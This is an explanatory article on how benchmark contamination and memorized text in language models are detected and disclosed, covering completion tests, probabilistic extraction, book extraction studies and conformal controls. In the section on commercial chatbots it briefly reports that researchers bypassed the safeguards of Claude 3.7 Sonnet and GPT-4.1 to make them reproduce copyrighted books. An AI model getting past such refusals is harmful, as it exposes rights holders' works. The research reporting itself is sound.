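"Equivalent" also covers more than contamination. One MBPP problem is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, which any programming course might include. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the training example was a different problem that the same algorithm solves, and a model that learns from such examples may just be learning to program. Near-verbatim restatements, paraphrases and translations, including into another programming language, made up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Even if everything the filters caught in CodeForces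 belonged to this narrower group, they would have missed about 60% of the group.

Anthropic found a similar leak in its own data. Its November 2025 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an AIME problem that asks for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model arrived at 27903/32768, whose parts add up to 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models had all survived its filters. A solution may share very little wording with its question, so a clean overlap check on the questions alone rules out little beyond close copies of them. Testers should also search for the text of published solutions.

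### How litigants and evaluators get access

American plaintiffs can compel a developer to open its training data for inspection during discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange evidence. Developers treat this data as a trade secret, so judges issue protective orders that limit who may see it, often to lawyers and outside experts. Sometimes other records are enough, such as the evidence of downloads in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) notes that copyright holders can seek remedies under EU enforcement law, which allows courts to order disclosure in infringement cases.

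Even after inspection, the news publishers and OpenAI still disagree about millions of works and about how well OpenAI can search its own data. Protective orders also keep many of the findings confidential, so evaluators learn only what the parties put in public filings.

Evaluators have no comparable power, and most of them test benchmarks that other people wrote. They can search most easily when a developer publishes its training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data from a late stage of Olmo 3's training. The institute, which had filtered its data and was reporting the model's ZebraLogic score, has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because the data was public, so it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than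 models whose data outsiders can't check.

Few developers are this open. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models. The developers of four had released the training data under open licenses, and those of another five had published overlap statistics and explained how they calculated them. The paper argued that developers should do one or the other whenever they report results on a public test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still listed overlap reporting among the industry's weak points, and companies' average transparency score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100.

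### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

More often, developers describe how they filtered their data. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the reports for nine models or model families and found that every method the developers named works by matching text. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 also mentions filtering by meaning but doesn't explain how. Newer reports often skip the subject or refer readers to older reports.

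Anthropic's description of its filtering for Claude Opus 4.5 is one of the more detailed. The company removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from its benchmarks, and those with more than 40% overlap in 20-token windows. The first rule would keep a blog post that quotes a single question with its answer, and Xu and colleagues found that such posts are one way benchmark items reach the web. The second rule is hard to reproduce because Anthropic doesn't say whether the 40% is a share of the document or of the benchmark item. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried to recreate the filters, their versions caught fewer than 1% of the CodeForces pairs.

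Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 again included a section on decontamination. *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company also filtered images but considered some leakage inevitable.

An evaluator most needs to know how much of each benchmark still overlaps with the training data after filtering. Anthropic says it confirmed "low levels of contamination for many evaluations", but its account of the filtering gives no rates. OpenAI's 2020 report on GPT-3 did include such rates.

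The EU now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The duty took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026, although models already on the market have until August 2027 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, list the top 10% of web domains by volume of text supplied, and report the total amount of text in one of three very broad ranges. They don't have to list individual works, and the summary template has no question about benchmarks.

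Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is of little use to an evaluator. It names Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub and Hugging Face as sources. Hugging Face hosts MATH-500 along with many other datasets, so listing it as a source doesn't show whether the model trained on that benchmark. In the part of the template meant for domains, the summary describes types of site and mentions endings such as .com and .org.

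Other developers' summaries have similar gaps. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl hadn't said which version. Contamination can vary greatly between versions. Xu and colleagues classed 0.6% of MATH-500 as dirty in one crawl from early 2025 and 7.8% in the next.

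On August 24, 2026, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered copyright compliance and other subjects (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), so they may lead to fuller summaries. California has a similar law. Orr (2026) warns in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that many people who want AI governed in the public interest may not appreciate how limited these mandates are.

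The Commission also recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that the summary doesn't list. A benchmark's creator could try this, but the answer would reveal little unless the benchmark had its own website. It would be more useful if developers searched their training data for submitted benchmark items and reported the number of matches under a stated rule, which would keep the rest of the data private. The modest cost of Xu and colleagues' index suggests that large developers could afford this. The publishers' dispute with OpenAI is a reason to have an independent expert confirm that the search covers every stage of training and finds test passages known to be in the data.

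## Prompting a model to reproduce a text

A tester who can't search the training data can still prompt the model to reproduce the text. If the model produces a long, distinctive passage that wasn't in the prompt, it almost certainly learned that passage in training. Copyright experts and benchmark evaluators both use this test, but on very different texts and with different scoring rules. A result such as "55% reproduced" can therefore be overwhelming evidence in one study and much weaker evidence in another.

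### Verbatim completion step by step

The tester first cuts the text into a prefix, which the model will see, and a suffix, which it must produce. Memorization researchers usually cut a 100-token passage in half. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the shortest suffix that the field accepts as evidence of extraction. Benchmark items vary in length and are often too short for this, so evaluators tend to cut by proportion, for example after 60% of a problem's words.

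The tester then gives the model the prefix alone. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, carries on from where the prefix stops. A chat model has been further trained to answer requests, and often responds to a fragment instead of continuing it. Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of model on the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The base model Qwen3-14B-Base reproduced the rest exactly in 43.6% of cases, while the chat model built on it did so in only 7.4%. The lower figure doesn't show that the chat model is less contaminated, because its training includes all of the base model's data.

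Anand found an even larger gap between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training the Qwen model further. The original model completes more than half of MATH-500, while the distilled model completed 2.6%. The further training may have erased the memorized text or only made the model less likely to reproduce it. Either way, anyone who tested only the distilled model would have missed the original's contamination. Testers should use the base model whenever the developer has released it.

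The model now writes its continuation, in most studies by greedy decoding.

Finally, the tester compares the continuation with the real suffix, usually after removing differences in spacing and capitalization. Under exact match, one wrong word counts as a failure. Overlap scores allow some errors. The most common one, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and converts its length into a score between 0 and 1. If a model gets one word wrong in a nine-word suffix, ROUGE-L is 8/9, or 0.89, which passes the usual threshold of 0.75.

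That tolerance suits novels better than mathematics, because a different spelling hardly matters in a novel. The MATH-500 question about perfect powers ends "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" A model that wrote 2¹² instead would still score 0.89, but the answer to the problem would change from 7 to 5.

### From one try to many

Greedy decoding can miss text that the model has memorized. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that Pythia 12B, an open research model, failed to complete. The correct token was the most probable one for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but only the second most probable for the 37th, so greedy decoding chose a different token there and did not reproduce the rest. Given the correct 37th token, every remaining token would again have been the most probable. When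 the model samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which measures the probability p that the model produces the suffix. This is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the suffix's tokens.

The probability that one sampled try fails is 1 − p. Separate tries are independent, so the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and

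chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To find how many tries give a chance q of success, one solves for n:

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% and q = 95%, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298 tries. With only 100 tries, a passage with a 1% chance of appearing on each try would fail to appear more than a third of the time.

| Probability per try | Chance within 10 tries | Chance within 100 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
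|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 16.2% | 83% | over 99.9% | 17 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched its predictions.

Anyone reporting an extraction rate should state the number of tries per item, because the rate can depend almost entirely on it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing each of a benchmark's 500 items on any one try. With one try per item, it would complete about 5 items (1%). With 298 tries per item, it would complete about 475 (95%) at least once. Reporting p, the chance of success on a single try, for each item avoids this problem, as long as the tester also gives the prompt and sampling settings, since p depends on both.

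The formula also applies to OpenAI's complaint that The New York Times needed tens of thousands of attempts to obtain its examples. A passage with a probability of 0.01% needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success. But 0.01% is still a very high probability for a specific 37-word sentence, so needing that many attempts is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

### Allowing for small differences

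The exact suffix is often only one of several versions a model might produce. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Meta's Llama 1 13B has a 14.3% chance of continuing one passage exactly, a 14.8% chance of producing a slightly different version (the one greedy decoding selects), and a 6.7% chance of producing another. If near-copies count, the total chance is at least 35.8%.

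Adding up the probabilities of every near-copy is impractical. If two tokens out of 50 may differ, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than a trillion acceptable suffixes. Sampling is slow too, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

The researchers used beam search instead. At each step, they extended each partial continuation by every likely next token and kept only the 20 most probable results. Memorized text has a high probability, so its near-copies tend to remain until the end. The summed probability of the final results that are close enough to the original is a lower bound on the total probability of all near-copies. Computing it takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

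Counting near-copies as well as exact copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages in the study, the chance of an exact copy was zero while the chance of a near-copy was above 85%. Evaluators could also count near-copies when testing benchmarks, since websites often reformat a problem's formulas or punctuation, but they should check that the near-copies keep the numbers.

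### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues applied probabilistic extraction to Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta has acknowledged using to train its first Llama models. In an early version of their study, they used 17 open-weight models and looked closely at 50 of the books, including some by the authors who sued Meta.

The researchers didn't know how developers had divided the books for training, so they tested overlapping passages. Starting at the first character of a book, they took 100 tokens, calculated the probability that the model would produce the last 50 (the suffix) given the first 50, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this. *The Great Gatsby* yielded about 27,000 tests. They then calculated how much of each book was covered by suffixes with a probability above a given threshold.

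| Model and book | p at least 50% | p at least 10% | p at least 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43.3% | 75.4% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.4% | 15.0% | 25.5% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter*, *1984* and *The Great Gatsby* almost entirely, but hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. The researchers suspected that models memorize more of popular books because other websites quote them so often. Popular benchmarks may be at similar risk, since people copy their questions into tutorials, code repositories and new datasets.

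Pythia 12B was trained on a collection that contains Books3, which includes *Harry Potter*, but it memorized effectively none of the book. If its developers had kept their data secret, a completion test would have provided no evidence that the book was in the training data.

The percentages in the table apply when someone supplies 50 tokens of the real book for every passage. They measure how much the model has memorized, not whether someone without the book could extract it. The researchers tested that separately. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first line of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time, feeding the model its own output as the next prompt. After nine attempts at finding suitable settings, they had a nearly identical copy of the whole book, with a word-level similarity of 0.992. The only other text they supplied was the next chapter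 heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

### Books in commercial chatbots

Outsiders can't run these calculations on most commercial models, because the providers don't release the necessary probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies on the generated text alone. In August and September 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 on 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue. If the result resembled the original, they kept asking for more. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before those models would continue the text.

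Exact match would be a poor measure for an entire novel, since a single missing word would count as failure. The researchers instead looked for matching passages, joined those separated by only a few words, and discarded every passage with fewer than 100 matching words. They divided the number of words that remained by the length of the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

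| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other combinations of model and book gave 10% or less, though the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced still came to about 3,700 words.

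These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% reflects how soon it refused, and the model may have memorized much more. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app by the end of November 2025, so the results may not hold for Anthropic's newer models.

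The control was a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models got past the opening. One novel is a very small control group, but that hardly matters for passages of thousands of words, because no model could reproduce them by chance.

The 100-word minimum also excluded imitation. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and a similar plot, but it scored zero because none of its text met the standard. A more lenient overlap score might have counted some of this text as memorization.

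### Guided completion of benchmark items

Evaluators were running completion tests on commercial models well before this. In 2023 one group asked ChatGPT to recite the first items of well-known datasets. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) found that this method gave no clear answer for GPT-4 on any dataset tested, probably because filters against reproducing copyrighted material blocked the output. Copyright safeguards can therefore hide benchmark contamination.

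Golchin and Surdeanu instead gave the model the beginning of an item and asked for the rest. In a "guided" prompt, they named the dataset and specified whether the item came from its training or test portion. In a "general" prompt, they asked for a continuation without naming the dataset. The first part of one item, from a language-understanding test called WNLI, describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." With the guided prompt, GPT-4 reproduced the second part exactly, "The cat waited at the top." With the general prompt, it wrote a longer sentence of its own.

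They took ten random items from each portion of seven datasets and tried two rules for detecting contamination. The first flagged a portion if the guided completions overlapped with the originals significantly more than the general ones did. The second flagged a portion if GPT-4, used as a judge, found at least one exact match or two near-exact matches among the completions. The second rule indicated that GPT-4 had trained on test or validation items from WNLI, AG News and XSum.

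The paper counts the second rule as right in 27 of 28 cases, meaning that it agreed with two human experts who had looked at the same completions and applied the same rule. This agreement shows that GPT-4 could recognize a match, but not whether the matches came from training. Golchin and Surdeanu got better evidence by training GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that it had previously failed to reproduce. Afterwards, it produced at least one exact match from each dataset.

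The first rule assumes that only contamination can explain better results with the guided prompt, which is doubtful. Naming a dataset can also improve results by indicating what its items look like. WNLI's creators made many second sentences by replacing a pronoun with the noun it might refer to. A model trained on a description of WNLI could turn "It waited at the top" into "The cat waited at the top" without having been trained on the item.

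### Completing MATH-500 questions

Wu and colleagues ran their test to explain a puzzle. Other researchers had found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models got better at MATH-500 even when further training rewarded their answers at random, which rarely helped Llama models. One possible explanation was that Qwen2.5 had already seen the problems. Wu and colleagues cut problems from six mathematics benchmarks after 40%, 60% or 80% of the text and let the models continue by greedy decoding. These are the shares of questions restored exactly from the first 60%:

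| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, and its models completed no questions exactly from either of the 2025 benchmarks. If they were just good at guessing how mathematics questions end, they should have completed at least a few of the new ones. A zero doesn't prove that the models never saw a benchmark, though, as MinervaMath shows. It dates from 2022, so they could have seen it, but its questions leave about twice as many words to restore as those of MATH-500, which makes an exact match harder.

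The length of the prefix also matters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 65.8% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 80% of the text, and 39.2% when given the first 40%. The 40% result is stronger evidence of memorization, because the model had to produce more text from a shorter prompt. At 80%, so little was left to guess that even Llama 3.1 8B completed 17.8%.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models gave the correct answer to the unfinished questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 72.2% when it saw the whole question. Their comparison with Llama 3.1 8B is nearly uninformative, because that model answered only 2.4% of the unfinished questions and 1.6% of the complete ones correctly. Its chat version is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% of the complete questions and 15.0% of the unfinished ones correctly,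 so it kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

The AIME results are more striking, though they involve very few problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 4 of the 30 problems from 2024 when given the whole question, and also 4 when given only the first 40%. On the 2025 problems, it solved 5 with the whole question and none with 40%. A model that does equally well when most of a question is missing has probably memorized the rest. These results don't show how much memorization raises the model's ordinary score.

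### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real open-source projects. The model sees a description of a problem and the project's code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The original programmers' fix, called the gold patch, and the discussions around it are public. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because many of its tests rejected correct solutions and partly because of contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for contamination.

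OpenAI's first clue came from its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when the Django project had introduced it.

OpenAI then automated the search. For every task, GPT-5 questioned three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to try different prompts and build on what had worked. After each turn, a separate judge model recorded how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For every strong case, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions. People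 then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published, one for each model.

These three examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and a request for its text and solution. It produced details of the description and the corrected pattern for valid usernames, and even gave the right line numbers. This is very strong evidence, because almost nothing in the prompt could have helped.
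- GPT-5.2 received an identification number and a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It produced the exact condition that the fix had added, which checks for a missing username or a missing password. The hint gives away the first half, so the evidence lies mainly in the second half and in the correct file and function.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy package, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were part of Astropy's public code before the fix. The model had certainly memorized the old code, which it would have been able to read during the test anyway. Its answer is much weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

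OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. The examples support this well for Gemini and fairly well for GPT-5.2. But like those in The Times's Exhibit J, they are selected successes. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks were strong cases, so the examples don't show how much of the benchmark each model had memorized.

A persistent questioner that already has the answer is good at finding leaks, but it also creates more chances for a false positive. OpenAI's second judge addresses part of this problem. The best reassurance is that OpenAI found fewer and milder cases when it ran the same procedure on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch there. If the questioning had produced the matches, it should have produced them on SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI would have made a stronger case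 by publishing the rates for both benchmarks.

### How much text is enough

The five studies differ in almost every choice a tester has to make:

| Study | What the prompt supplies | What the model must produce | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 50 tokens of a book | The next 50 tokens | A high probability for the exact text |
| Ahmed and colleagues | A short piece of a book's opening | The rest of the book | Near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words |
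| Golchin and Surdeanu | The dataset's name and part of an item | The rest of the item | One exact or two near-exact matches in ten items |
| Wu and colleagues | 40%, 60% or 80% of a question | The rest of the question | An exact match |
| OpenAI | A task's number, often with hints | The task's text or its solution | A judge model's rating |

Length is the most important difference, because short matches happen by chance and can easily mislead, as a recent dispute over books shows. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), leading models can reproduce large parts of copyrighted books after further training, in some cases as much as 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who co-wrote both of the book studies above, objects that these figures count every match of five or more words, even ordinary phrases such as "two cups on the table". The study generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains,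 giving such phrases many chances to appear. Cooper adds that some prompts may have given away the wording, and that the study lacked the controls needed to measure false alarms.

Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, but objects to presenting them beside a much larger number that rests on weaker evidence. Cooper decided to publish the objection after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the study in court.

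Most benchmark items would be too short to meet the 37-word standard that Cooper defends. According to Anand, the last 40% of a MATH-500 question has a median length of 11 words, and in 36% of the questions it has eight or fewer. If a model has a 90% chance of producing each token correctly, it has a 0.5% chance of reproducing a 50-token suffix but a 21% chance of reproducing a 15-token suffix, which is roughly 11 words. A model could therefore complete many short questions just because their endings are predictable.

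A single 11-word completion proves little, but a benchmark has many questions to test. The 54.6% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed amounts to 273 separate questions, compared with none of the 100 in LiveMathBench, which is hard to explain without contamination. This evidence is weaker for identifying which particular questions leaked than for showing that many did. An evaluator who wants to identify them needs comparable unseen questions to tell memory from good guessing.

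Evaluators could also choose longer targets. In most of these tests, the model has to finish the question, although a leaked answer is more likely to distort the score. Every problem in the MATH dataset has a written solution, often several sentences long. Evaluators could supply the whole question and the first line of the solution, then calculate the probability that the model produces the next 50 tokens. A capable model may reach the same answer, but it is unlikely to produce the same 50 tokens unless it has seen them before. For problems with long enough solutions, this would let evaluators meet the standard researchers already apply to books.

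## Ruling out text the model could have predicted

A model can reproduce a text it never trained on if the prompt reveals the text or if the text is easy to predict. A match is therefore weak evidence of memorization until the tester measures how often the same procedure produces matches with text the model can't have seen.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a test deliberately designed to be useless for detecting memorization. They gave a chat version of OLMo 2 32B some passages and told it to repeat them word for word. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries newer than that data, so the first figure is not evidence of memorization.

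The same flaw is harder to spot in a method that researchers have proposed. The tester searches for any string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen text, and counts the text as memorized if the string is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly relaxed version of this test to Meta's Llama 2 13B. A 14-token prompt made the model produce hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing every shot you don't take. But a 22-token prompt also made it produce a 23-token remark that basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. That prompt reused several of Brunson's words. The test therefore doesn't show that Llama 2 memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

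### The conformal test step by step

Cooper and colleagues propose a conformal test, which is based on how a text's score ranks among the scores of matched controls. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model has memorized a particular MATH-500 problem and has 99 controls.

1. The evaluator chooses the controls in the same way as the suspect problem, so that they share its source, format and length. The only difference is that the model can't have trained on them, for example because their authors wrote them later.
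2. The evaluator fixes the whole procedure in advance and scores every control with it. The score might be the probability that the model assigns to the last 40% of a problem, given the first 60%.
3. The evaluator sets the threshold. For N controls and a target false-positive rate α, it is the Kth-highest control score, where K is α × (N + 1), rounded down. With 99 controls and a 5% target, K is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score.
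4. The evaluator scores the suspect problem in exactly the same way, and claims memorization only if its score is above the threshold. A tie doesn't count.

If the model had never seen the suspect problem, the problem's score would be the same kind of score as the controls', so it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It would beat the fifth-highest control only by landing in the top five, which has a probability of 5 in 100, or 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores.

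The strictest possible threshold is the highest control score. With 99 controls, an unseen problem has a 1 in 100 chance of beating them all, so 1% is the lowest false-positive rate the evaluator can guarantee, however extreme the suspect problem's score. Lower rates require more controls:

| Controls | Lowest attainable rate | Threshold for a 5% target | Rate guaranteed |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 30 | 3.2% | Highest score | 3.2% |
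| 60 | 1.6% | Third-highest | 4.9% |
| 99 | 1.0% | Fifth-highest | 5.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 250th-highest | 5.0% |

Anand looked for false alarms in seven models using 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, so the row for 60 controls applies. Only the 30 problems from 2026 are newer than all seven models, and with 30 controls the lowest attainable false-alarm rate is 3.2%. That may be adequate for a preliminary check, but it is a weak basis for accusing a developer of training on a particular problem.

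The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. A particular set may contain unusually predictable or obscure problems. With 99 controls and a 5% target, the actual rate will be between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of possible sets. With 5,000 controls and a 0.1% target, Cooper and colleagues give a range of 0.03% to 0.20%.

Testing many items also produces more false alarms. An evaluator who tests all 500 MATH-500 problems at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect about 25 false alarms from a model that has seen none of them. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the evaluator would need 500 / 0.05 − 1 = 9,999 controls.

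A less demanding approach, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. But with 99 controls and a 5% limit, it can't flag any of the 500 problems unless it flags at least 100, so it could miss a small leak. Copyright experts face the same difficulty if they try thousands of passages and present the best match, but not if they choose one passage in advance.

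A score below the threshold doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the text. A different prompt might have brought it out.

### Choosing the controls

If the controls are harder to predict than the text being tested, the threshold will be too low and the test will raise too many false alarms. AIME problems could cause this problem when used as controls for MATH-500, because they are generally longer. Cutting both at 60% leaves more words to guess in an AIME problem, so a chance match is less likely.

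Controls that the model has seen cause the opposite error. They score high and raise the threshold, so the test misses memorized text. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia passages they used as controls, even though the entries dated from after the model's training. Removing those 12 raised their estimate of memorization at the strictest threshold from 0.44% of passages to 3.06%. A developer whose controls contained a few leaked items could therefore report almost no memorization in good faith.

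Anand notes that other researchers found versions of several AIME 2025 problems that had been online before the contest, so a recent publication date is not enough to show that a control is new to the model. An evaluator should search the web for every control, especially those with the highest scores, because they set the threshold.

Sometimes no good control exists. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by him to compare with the old ones. In such cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest using other recent mysteries or general prose and stating that the match is loose. The same advice would suit benchmarks whose creators no longer write questions.

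### Why short matches mislead

Cooper and colleagues ran the comparison on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens.

| Length of suffix | Members reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of member rate |
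|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

Greedy decoding either reproduces a suffix or doesn't, so the test needs no threshold. The false-positive floor is (controls reproduced + 1) / (total controls + 1).

Someone who tested only the training passages would have reported about ten times as much memorization at 10 tokens as at 50. But the same test finds roughly a quarter of the 10-token rate in unseen text. The 50-token rate for unseen text comes from a single control that turned out to contain older text, so the true rate is probably even lower.

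Token probabilities show the difference between short and long suffixes more clearly. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix counts as memorized only if the model gives it a probability above 95%, because many endings the model never saw in training are nearly certain too. A 50-token suffix needs a probability of only about 1 in 110,000. The researchers subtracted the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above each threshold, which left 2.64% for the long suffixes and 1.06% for the short ones. The longer suffixes produce far fewer verbatim matches but detect more memorization.

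The typical MATH-500 ending is about 15 tokens long, which is near the unfavorable end of this range, although the Wikipedia error rates don't apply directly to math problems.

### Testing a whole book

A copyright plaintiff usually wants to know how much of one book a model has memorized, so there is no larger population of passages to sample from. Cooper and colleagues therefore use what they call a census. They score every overlapping 50-token passage in the book and in a newer book by the same author, then take the newer book's highest score as the threshold.

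The control should contain no text the model saw in training. *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama 3.1 70B has certainly seen. The researchers removed such quotations before setting the threshold.

| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Share above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
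|---|---|---:|---:|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B are between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even such tiny probabilities can be evidence of memorization, because a probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens means an average of about 38% per token, which is very high for a novelist's prose. No passage that the control book's author wrote for that book reached its threshold.

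The census has no known false-positive rate. Neighboring passages share most of their text, so they aren't independent samples, and a different control book might have had a higher maximum. The last column of the table best addresses this concern, showing that more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* would still pass if its threshold were 100,000 times higher.

Much of this text is impossible to extract in practice, so Cooper and colleagues call text "extractable memorization" only if it passes the comparison with controls and a tester is almost certain to obtain it within a stated number of attempts. Within 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, and the share rises to 18.7% if up to five of the 50 tokens may differ.

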